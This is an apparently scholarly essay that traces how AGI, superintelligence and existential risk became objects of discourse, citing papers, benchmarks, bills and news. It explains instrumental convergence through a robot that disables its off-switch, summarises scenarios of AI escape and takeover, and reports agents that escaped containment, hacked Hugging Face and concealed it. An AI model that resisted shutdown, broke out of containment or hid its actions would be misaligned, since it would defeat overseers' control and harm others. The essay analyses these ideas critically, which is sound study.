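Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to remove this vagueness. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this they borrow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists arrived at that theory by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten abilities and gave each ten points, so that a system with 100% is an AGI. They scored two OpenAI models:

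| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's seven points for reasoning include full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know. It got two of the four points for induction, and none for adaptation, in which the test-taker has to infer an unstated sorting rule from hearing whether each answer was right. For memory retrieval it got four of six points for producing ideas and words fluently, but none of the four for avoiding invented facts. It got nothing for storing memories because it could not do things like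 recall a grocery list from an earlier day. (OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, so the scores illustrate the scheme rather than the present state of AI.)

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, a 2025 response, objects to adding the ten scores because excellence in one ability can then hide the complete absence of another. Multiplying the scores instead would give GPT-5 a total of zero, because it scored zero for memory storage. The objection affects only partial scores, since an AGI needs full marks under either method.

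A more basic difficulty is that the theory describes how abilities go together in people. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that in a person would suggest severe amnesia. The ten abilities may still be worth testing separately, but the evidence that they make up general intelligence comes from studies of people.

The theory doesn't determine which abilities go on the list either. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts sixteen broad abilities in one standard version, and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that they want to measure the mind, not its sensors and actuators. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives sensory and motor ability half the total weight. A system with perfect cognitive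 scores and no body would get 50% under that scheme, while Hendrycks and colleagues would not deduct anything for the missing body.

Google DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026, when Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) proposed their own list of ten cognitive faculties. Their comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Kahn reports that a system would have to match the median person on all ten faculties. This looks like an easier standard than a well-educated adult, but social cognition is one of the ten faculties, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues assign two points in a hundred to understanding what others know or believe.

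Chollet rejects lists of this kind. He thinks intelligence is how efficiently someone learns a new skill, whatever they already know. His ARC-AGI-3 test puts the player in an unfamiliar game without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes what the player has to do: explore, model how the game works, set goals and carry out a plan. Leading models before GPT-6 Astra scored about 1%. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 had reached 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 97.72%.

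The foundation's policy is that its tests must advance as AI does, so a perfect score is a reason to write a harder test. Critics call this moving the goalposts. Chollet had stated a principle behind the policy in 2024, that AGI will have arrived once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Under this principle the series of tests can end, but the people who write them have considerable influence over when.

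### Values in the definitions

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) sort definitions of AGI and human-level AI by the choices behind them. They argue that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. People who define AGI must therefore decide which abilities are worth having, and they often present this decision as a technical one.

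One such choice is whether to measure economic value. OpenAI's charter does, as does the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's "employment test" of 2005, which measures what fraction of ordinary jobs machines can do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, would give a machine $100,000 and see whether it can make $1 million from it within months. These tests exclude unpaid work, such as caring for a parent, from the definition.

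Defining AGI also involves choosing whether to include physical tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find it odd that Morris and colleagues exclude them without explaining why, since checking whether a machine has made coffee is no harder than checking whether it has written a good essay. Another choice is whether to count results or processes. Counting only results means deciding that consciousness, or learning as a child does, is not part of the concept.

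Blili-Hamelin and colleagues show that researchers who say they want only a common vocabulary for comparing systems don't stay neutral. Morris and colleagues, for example, started with that aim but then argued that tests should reflect what people value beyond money, even where this is harder to measure.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also recall the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 remark that intelligence is what the tests test. The remark applies well to *A Definition of AGI*, which counts a system as an AGI if it passes the tests. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues rightly don't regard values in a definition as a defect. Somebody has to choose whether memory should count, but once they have, GPT-5's failure to remember the grocery list is a fact.

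Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, name six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. The "illusion of consensus" arises when people share a word and assume they share a goal. "Supercharging bad science" happens when vague concepts lead to experiments that nobody can refute, or when researchers present an exploratory result as a test they had planned. Researchers "presume value-neutrality" when they treat political choices as technical. In a "goal lottery", a goal wins through luck or incentives rather than merit, as when researchers chase top benchmark scores because these bring money and reputation. "Generality debt" builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The sixth trap is "normalized exclusion". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask researchers to include more disciplines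 and communities and to pursue several specific goals.

The first trap, the illusion of consensus, fits press releases better than research. Burnell and colleagues open by saying there is no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the term lacks a concrete definition, and the 2024 taxonomy begins by noting that no definition is agreed. "Nobody agrees what AGI is" may be the most regular statement in the discourse, and it usually introduces a new way of defining, measuring or sorting AGI. An archaeologist looks for this kind of regularity. It also suggests that researchers can keep a discourse going without any illusion of consensus, as we would expect from Krarup's account of problems.

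### Incompatible AGIs in one discourse

To explain how crime became a psychiatric object, Foucault had to find what connected the settings, authorities and schemes he had listed, because the list alone did not explain it. The same is true of AGI as an object of discourse.

Psychologists' tests of people now connect with engineers' tests of software. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory of human abilities, co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*. When a chatbot forgets yesterday's conversation, this connection turns a missing feature for saving it into a deficit in long-term memory, which other researchers can measure, explain or try to treat.

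Laboratories also depend on benchmark makers for outside scores, and benchmark makers depend on laboratories for models to test, so they have to settle who controls the test conditions. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses side by side. The contract linked researchers' judgement to payments between companies, and investors link declarations to their own holdings. Nvidia, for instance, had invested $30 billion in OpenAI seven months before Huang's announcement.

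By Foucault's test for a discursive formation, one group of relations should be able to produce mutually exclusive objects. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, provides evidence that the rival AGIs exclude one another. He used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to judge, under rival families of definition, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim, while DeepMind's levels, the psychometric approach and Chollet's approach did not. The economic approach gave no answer without evidence that machines were replacing workers, and sceptics of the whole idea declined to give a verdict. He chose and scored the definitions himself, so somebody else should repeat the exercise, but a simple example supports him. A well-educated adult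 would meet the standard for AGI set by Hendrycks and colleagues but not the standard of generating $100 billion in profit.

People treat one verdict on AGI as refuting another, which they would not do if these were just different things with one name, like a river bank and a bank that lends money. Marcus answered Huang, and Forrester answered Marcus. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, but he also has a separate ten-point list with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, which includes writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay. Forrester complained that some of the ten points were closer to superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond those of the best humans. Huang, Marcus and Forrester all assumed that there was one question, whether AGI had arrived, and that a comparison with people would answer it.

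The rival definitions also fit Foucault's idea of a point of diffraction, because each leads to further objects. Defining AGI by economic value leads to discussion of the share of jobs machines can do. The psychometric approach leads to AGI scores and to what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "jagged" profile, strong in some abilities and very weak in others.

It is less clear that the formation is new. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace the goal of human-level AI back to the 1950s, and in 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in written conversation. If the question is as broad as "when is a machine as intelligent as we are?", Turing and Huang belong to the same discourse. The case for a break around 2010 rests on the relations, because Turing's test had no investors and no licence that would expire when a machine passed it.

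In "The Uncontroversial 'Thingness' of AI" (2023), the anthropologist of technology Lucy Suchman asks how AI came to be treated as a single thing despite the many controversies around it. "AI" covers many techniques, used in particular places and with particular effects, and she argues that even critics help to make it one thing when they debate what "it" will do. Her argument applies at least as well to AGI. By disagreeing about whether AGI had arrived, Huang and Marcus both made it more familiar as something that could arrive.

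An archaeology of AGI runs the same risk because it puts the term in its title and collects everything said about it. It can reduce the risk by distinguishing what AGI means in the contract from what it means to the psychologists. Suchman is less convincing if she means that only the label holds the techniques together. A single trained model can write a program, translate a letter and play an unfamiliar game, and someone who had never heard of AGI might still want a word for that range of abilities.

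She recommends asking what problem a technology is supposed to solve, and for whom. The same question applies to definitions. For some years, OpenAI and Microsoft tried to settle when certain payments would stop by defining AGI. In April 2026 they set a year and a maximum amount instead.

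## Superintelligence and its network of concepts

For about fifty years, superintelligence had nothing like the contracts and tests that prompted arguments about AGI. A few writers kept it under discussion by working out what would follow if it existed. Until legislators took it up, an archaeologist of discourse could learn more about it from its concepts than from its institutions.

### The last invention

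The British statistician I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965. Much of the paper concerns how such a machine might store and recall meanings, and hardly anyone discusses that part now. People quote one short passage, whose argument goes roughly like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass anybody, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
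2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

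The third step follows from the first two. Good uses the word "unquestionably" for the fourth, but it depends on two assumptions he leaves out. The machine must be able to design something better than itself, not just design better than people do, and later improvements must not become so difficult that progress slows to a stop.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave the question of difficulty a mathematical form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He divided the skilled effort that goes into improving a system (its "optimization power", O) by how hard the system is to improve (its "recalcitrance", R). The result is the rate at which its intelligence, I, grows:

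dI/dt = O/R

While people do the work, O depends on them. Once the system does most of the work itself, O rises with I. If R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But if R rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel, intelligence grows at a steady rate, and there is no explosion. Whether Good was right therefore depends on R, which nobody could measure in 1965 or in 2014.

Good's paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of such a machine. By 1998 he had changed his mind. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), he wrote in autobiographical notes that "survival" should probably be "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping a takeover by machines. He could reverse his advice and keep the first four steps because he had given up only the hope that the machine would be docile.

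### Concepts that answer objections

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Good in "The Coming Technological Singularity", a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. He thought the machine Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. His "singularity" is the point beyond which our existing models of the future stop working. He described four ways to reach it: computers that "wake up", networks that do the same, closer links between people and computers, and biological improvements to the human brain. In the last two, the superhuman intelligence would be partly or wholly human.

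Bostrom defined superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He connected the concept to two theses he had published in 2012, each of which answers a natural objection.

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence's only goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible. The thesis is his answer to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would understand what is right and do it. It concerns whether such a mind is possible, not how likely anyone is to build one.

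Bostrom uses *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals favour the same means, to answer another objection, that only a malicious machine would be dangerous. He built on "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to prove a theorem could both use more computers, and both would do better if nobody switched them off. Bostrom's list of such means also includes improving one's own intelligence and keeping one's present goals.

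*Recursive self-improvement* is the usual name for the loop in Good's fourth step, but its meaning has shifted. In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, imagined a "seed AI", a program that would understand and rewrite its own code. In "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, the loop involves a whole company. Copies of one AI system do the research that leads to the next, and no system has to rewrite itself to start the process. An early system makes this research 50% faster. A later one writes code better than any human but speeds up research only about fourfold, because experiments still take computing time.

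In November 2026 evaluators were already trying to measure the loop at Anthropic. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that the use of AI in research accounted for most of the acceleration.

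### What people accept, borrow and remember

Foucault distinguished the statements that a discourse accepts or disputes from those it borrows from other subjects and those it keeps only as part of its history. Most writers on superintelligence accept that nothing keeps machines below the human level, and that AI can take over AI research. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) says that scientists have predicted recursive self-improvement "for many decades", which gives Good's conclusion the standing of a tradition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) concentrates on other problems that would need attention if the explosion came, such as new weapons and a takeover by whoever controls the superintelligence.

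Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out a less often stated assumption, that technical progress will continue without serious interruption. It underlies both recent scenarios in which people gradually lose control and those in which AI reaches a singularity by improving itself. One of the models he cites explicitly assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. Jedlička objects that people notice what is happening to them and resist, and that the mere expectation of a singularity could cause social upheaval before any machine did. His objection is strong against such models but weaker against "AI 2027", where officials may decide to slow down.

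The borrowed statements come from many fields. In "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013), Yudkowsky used the economic idea of a return on investment to ask how much a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Vinge compared the singularity to the appearance of human beings, who can think through problems far faster than natural selection can solve them. "How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?" (2016) draws on psychological research on human expertise to estimate how far AI could surpass people and how easily.

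Fiction has been part of the discussion of superintelligence from the beginning. Good thought it curious that people seldom discussed his point outside science fiction, and Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* still introduces the subject with *The Matrix* and *The Terminator*. "AI 2027" is a story, and so is the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares follow an invented AI called Sable as it escapes and takes over. A story makes the argument easier to picture, but it has to follow one route to disaster, and readers who find that route unlikely may wrongly think they have refuted the argument.

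Good's theory of meaning is now only a memory, and few people still expect a programmer to write a seed AI by hand. Vinge's idea of a computer that wakes up is harder to classify. Bostrom's argument doesn't require a conscious machine, and many researchers regard consciousness as a distraction. But Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on catastrophic risk from AI and found that a considerable proportion define the AI by consciousness, sentience or other inner states. In *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, Rep. Sherman's office warns of a self-aware "creature" with its own ambitions. A statement that one group has dropped may still be current in another, and Foucault's scheme has no rule for deciding which group's memory counts.

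### From a rational agent to a trained network

Instrumental convergence relies on a model of a rational agent that mathematicians and economists developed for other purposes. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between gambles are consistent in certain ways (for instance, they never run in a circle), one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

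Omohundro applied this model to machines. A hypothetical delivery robot assigns a utility of 1 to the parcel's arrival and 0 to anything else. If people can switch the robot off, the parcel has an 80% chance of arriving. If the robot first disables the switch, the chance is 90%. The expected utilities are 0.8 and 0.9, so the robot disables the switch. It does this without any fear of death, and it would do the same for any other task in which being switched off made success less likely. The designers could prevent this by giving the robot a reason to leave the switch alone, but only if they anticipated the problem.

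Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of parameters until its outputs score well on some measure. The finished model contains no table of utilities, and it need not calculate that measure or act to increase it. To apply the robot's reasoning to the model, one must also assume that it pursues outcomes consistently enough for expected utility to predict its behaviour, including in situations its training never covered.

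"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, describes how training could produce a program that pursues a goal. Training is a search for programs that score well. A program that itself searches for ways to reach a goal might score very well, so training might find one. But its goal only has to have produced good scores *during training*, so it may differ from what the developers wanted.

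Yudkowsky and Soares make this more plausible with a comparison from biology. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who enjoy sweet food and use contraception. The comparison supports applying a model from decision theory to a kind of machine that neither biologists nor decision theorists had in mind. This adds a place where the reasoning could fail, though it doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

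Critics have questioned both the concept of utility maximisation and its transfer to trained networks. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. Even a robot that only twitches maximises a function that assigns the highest utility to twitching. Calling a network a utility maximiser therefore predicts nothing until somebody specifies which outcomes have high utility. Alex Turner also criticised the transfer, although he had done much to make instrumental convergence precise. In 2021 he and his colleagues proved that, in a certain class of mathematical models, the best policy for most goals keeps options open. A year later, in "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target", he warned against assuming that a network trained by reward will have reward as its goal.

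A recent incident fits both ways of speaking. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for an assignment, and tried to hide what they had done. A decision theorist could say that the assignment made other people's computers useful to the agents, as instrumental convergence predicts. Someone following Turner could say instead that training had rewarded finished assignments and so strengthened the habits that helped finish them. Both accounts explain the break-in, but they may predict different behavior from such agents when they have no assignment.

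### Building it, aligning it, banning it

People who share these concepts recommend opposite courses of action. Foucault called the place where a discourse divides in this way a point of diffraction, and "AI 2027" contains one. It has a single storyline until the autumn of 2027, by which time a fictional American company has an AI system that does research at enormous speed and shows signs of working against its makers. A committee must then decide whether to keep using the system, and the reader chooses between two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China and its AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems whose reasoning it can check. Both endings rely on the same ideas about self-improvement and goals.

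In September 2026, President Trump argued for building superintelligence first, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. He adopts Good's idea that the first such machine would be decisive, but omits the proviso that it must be docile. Winning the race would gain the owner nothing if the machine did not obey.

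People who want to align superintelligence (to make it do what people intend) treat Good's proviso as a research programme. MacAskill and Moorhouse find it "tempting" to align a superintelligent AI and then rely on it to solve our other problems, but they add that some problems will arise before it could help.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and that if anyone builds one with methods like today's, everyone will die. They want an international ban, and suggest a limit as low as eight of the best chips of 2024 for anyone whose computers aren't monitored by inspectors. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, is milder. It calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work will be done "safely and controllably". Good would have let the machine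 explain how to control it, whereas under the Statement scientists and the public would have to be satisfied before it was built.

Five months later the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the Statement in a draft bill as one of the grounds for halting the construction of AI data centres.

Some employees of the companies trying to build superintelligence also support a ban. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". An executive who wanted to build it could have said the same, but would disagree with him about what to do.

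Foucault required the alternatives at a point of diffraction to be incompatible. Banning superintelligence and building it first are clearly incompatible. But a company can try to build superintelligence and align it at the same time, and most of the leading companies say they are doing both. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that his company needed more time to catch up on "safety, alignment, and security", according to Common Dreams. Alignment is therefore a real alternative to building only for those who would stop building if alignment failed.

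### Dismissing it

*Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026) reports that the two journalists group Gary Marcus with the linguist Emily Bender as sceptics who think that flaws in language models will keep them from anything like superintelligence. But Marcus, who helped to write a definition of AGI, doubts the method, while Bender rejects the vocabulary. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat "AI" itself as a marketing term, and talk of machine minds as part of the hype. On this view, anyone who asks when AI will become superintelligent has already accepted misleading terms.

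In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp are closer to Marcus in this respect. They define superintelligence much as Bostrom does, as a hypothetical system whose general abilities exceed those of humans across most domains. They object to treating its arrival as inevitable and to letting it crowd out harms that AI is already doing. Someone who wants a ban could agree that its arrival is not inevitable, since a ban would otherwise be pointless.

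*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* challenges the concepts more directly by denying that intelligence is a single linear quantity. If that is right, the *I* in Bostrom's equation no longer stands for any one thing that could grow. Good's argument survives better. His definition requires a machine to surpass people in every intellectual activity, which makes sense without a common scale, and his loop only requires machines to get better at designing machines. The paper also argues that even a system of outstanding general intelligence might fail at some tasks that seem obvious to us, so chatbots' silly mistakes would be weak evidence that they lack general intelligence.

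### A concept in a bill

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by September 2026 there were bills to ban superintelligent AI in both the United States and Britain. The American one, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Its definition of superintelligence changed before they introduced it. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released on 3 September, included systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. That would have covered a machine no better than a well-educated adult, which most people would call an AGI. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill itself covers only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks.

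A system also counts as superintelligent under the bill if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Bostrom needed orthogonality and instrumental convergence to argue that a superintelligence might be dangerous. This criterion makes danger part of the meaning of superintelligence, so nobody has to prove that such a system would want to harm anyone, only that it could. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for violations and compare this with the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

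The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason, the bill lists six of these, and any one makes a system illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Another is the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call mentions three more: the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

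Someone who knew the theory could guess where much of this list came from. The bill contains both meanings of self-improvement. Automating research is the company-wide loop of "AI 2027", and modifying one's own functions is Yudkowsky's older seed AI. Legisletter's *S. 2938* shows that a 2025 bill had already expressed concern about systems that modify themselves to escape human control. Given instrumental convergence, one would expect deception and hacking from a system with almost any ambitious goal. They are harmful enough to regulate in their own right, but here they also count as signs of something worse, much as theft did for a nineteenth-century psychiatrist.

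Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI that leading laboratories are developing now, because the sponsors say in their press release that today's models can already automate research and hack into computers. The sponsors might welcome this, since they also want to pause work on systems whose training takes 10^25 or more operations. But the objection identifies a weakness in the bill: an inspector can count operations, while a court would need a theory of how superintelligence comes about to decide what "could lead to" it, and experts disagree about that. In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" aimed at recursive self-improvement alone. He and his colleagues would have to define recursive self-improvement, which appears once in the present bill without a definition.

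## Existential risk and who may speak about it

Sanders and Casar's bill would ban any system that could destroy or disempower humanity. Writers on AI call such an outcome an existential catastrophe. The idea goes back to Bostrom's paper *Existential risks* (2002), published twelve years before *Superintelligence*. Bostrom called a risk existential if its outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

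His list of existential risks included asteroid impacts, nuclear war, engineered diseases, runaway nanotechnology, a badly programmed superintelligence and a repressive world government that never falls. He left out a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years, because humanity could recover from either.

The dangers on the list have little in common except their possible outcome. An astronomer can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and a virologist knows how diseases spread, but neither has special knowledge of the other's subject, or of computers. Someone who speaks about existential risk in general has to claim a different competence, which is comparing outcomes. Bostrom, a philosopher, claimed it in 2002. He added that people can't learn about these risks by trial and error, since nobody would be left to learn from the error. So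 no one could gain authority by seeing many cases, as a nineteenth-century doctor did.

### How extinction became a subject

Two recent histories explain how people came to study human extinction. Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas who has worked with Bostrom's former institute at Oxford, wrote the more sympathetic one, *X-Risk* (2020). He distinguishes extinction from religious apocalypse, which completes a divine plan. Thinking about extinction requires imagining a universe that continues with nobody left to value anything in it. For centuries most European thinkers found this hard to take seriously, because they assumed that nature never permanently loses anything of value. Diderot, one of Moynihan's examples, accepted that humanity might die out but expected nature to produce it again. Moynihan dates the change to the Enlightenment and regards it as an achievement, because people could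 take responsibility for their future once they saw that nothing guaranteed it.

The philosopher Émile Torres gives a more gradual account in *Human Extinction* (2023). Christianity first had to lose some of its hold, since people who expected a Last Judgement could hardly imagine humanity ceasing to exist. Scientists also had to find things that could kill everybody. In the 1850s physicists concluded that the Earth must eventually become too cold for life. Hydrogen bomb tests a century later showed that people might cause their own extinction, and in the 1980s evidence that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs made extinction by natural disaster credible too. Torres thinks the latest change, around 2000, was different because writers such as Bostrom had begun to anticipate technologies that did not yet exist, rather than discovering a new way for humanity to die out.

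The two accounts are fairly compatible if Moynihan is explaining when extinction became thinkable and Torres when it became likely enough to worry about. They differ more over Bostrom's treatment of the idea. Torres spent ten years in the movement around these ideas before becoming one of its harshest critics. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), a discussion hosted by Justin Hendrix, Torres argues that an existential catastrophe means anything that prevents one particular utopia, in which people re-engineer themselves, settle space and run computers full of happy simulated minds.

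This is a fair criticism of the second half of Bostrom's definition, because his paper counts it as a catastrophe if human life goes on but never becomes "posthuman". Jacob Metcalf, a researcher in the same discussion, goes too far when he says that for these writers existential risk is "humans continuing to exist", because Bostrom's definition also covers everybody's death, which a person can fear without wanting to leave the Earth.

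### Standing without a licence

Foucault found that the right to speak as a doctor depended largely on degrees and laws. No examination qualifies anyone to speak about existential risk, so speakers get their standing from other sources.

Philosophers claim skill in reasoning about cases that nobody has observed, while forecasters rely on their record of predictions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 "superforecasters", who had done unusually well at predicting events a few years ahead, and 80 experts on various dangers. After months of argument, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI specialist put it at 3%. The specialists knew more about AI. The superforecasters had better records, but on questions that were soon settled, and it isn't clear how much that skill helps in predicting events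 as far off as 2100.

Scientists who speak about existential risk draw authority from their prizes and inventions. In June 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that alarm about AI was loudest "from the developers who designed it", and proposed steps towards governing AI worldwide. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object that he presented one camp's view as the judgement of experts in general. They also doubt that technical knowledge can settle the matter, because knowing how present systems work says little about a machine that nobody has built. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award in 2018 and a Nobel Prize in 2024, has similarly said that optimists and pessimists about AI differ in temperament, and described himself as "mildly depressed".

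The heads of AI companies know better than almost anyone what their laboratories are building, but they also have a great deal of money at stake. The investor Marc Andreessen claimed that chief executives who warn of disaster want regulations that would protect them from new competitors. Chief executives who deny the danger also have an interest, so the same suspicion applies to them.

An employee who resigns can answer this suspicion. Hinton left Google in May 2023 over his fears about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the writers of "AI 2027", left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. His refusal was good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong, and his inside knowledge began to go out of date when he left.

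Others find it harder to be heard. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), based on interviews with experts, reports a complaint that even a conference meant for both AI safety and AI ethics leaned towards safety, because "the safety groups have money and presence". Researchers in AI ethics mostly study harms AI already causes, such as wrongful arrests after face recognition errors. Unlike people who speak about extinction, they can point to victims.

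### Institutes, forums and desks inside the companies

*Existential risk*, by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, records that Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. The institute lent the university's name to the subject. By the time it closed in 2024, much of the discussion had moved elsewhere. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world, AI safety researchers escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

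The most detailed study of the AI safety community is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an ethnography that Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published in 2024. They asked how a community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge develops and maintains itself. They examined its forecasting, research papers, prize competitions, and online community-building through forums and career advice. They didn't estimate how many people take part in these activities.

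Ahmed and her colleagues describe a typical path into the field. A computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models. Ahmed adds in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that recruits came mainly from computing, engineering, mathematics and statistics, with some from philosophy and physics. They post research on forums without peer review, and others build on it quickly. The community also has its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations.

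Money helped the community grow. When Ahmed's group began work in 2022, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding the field through his Future Fund. He supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and effort. That September the fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates about AI, including a 15% chance of catastrophe if people built AGI by 2070. The fund collapsed with his company two months later, but the community kept growing.

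Much of this would be true of any young field with a rich patron, and Ahmed says the community uses philanthropies and think tanks as others always have. Her remarks about disclosure are more damaging. She and her colleagues found forum posts in which people advised one another not to mention a project's link to effective altruism. A legislator who doesn't know that a think tank, its funder and its pollster belong to one movement may think they are independent of one another.

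Laboratories have the systems that everyone else is talking about, and they employ the people who study them there. In the autumn of 2026 two companies announced access for outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) said that six people from METR would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

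Anthropic compared its METR evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but the comparison is only partly right. The evaluators have less power, because they are there by the company's agreement, whereas bank examiners get their powers from the law and a bank can't remove them. But METR can publish, which gives the evaluators more of a public voice than bank examiners, who usually keep their findings confidential. Unlike a professor or a former employee, the evaluators also have current knowledge of a company that doesn't employ them.

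### Estimates, signatures and reports

The most familiar way to speak about existential risk is to give a number. Senator Chuck Schumer once asked everyone at a meeting for their "p(doom)", the probability they put on an AI catastrophe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says 99%, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, says less than 1%.

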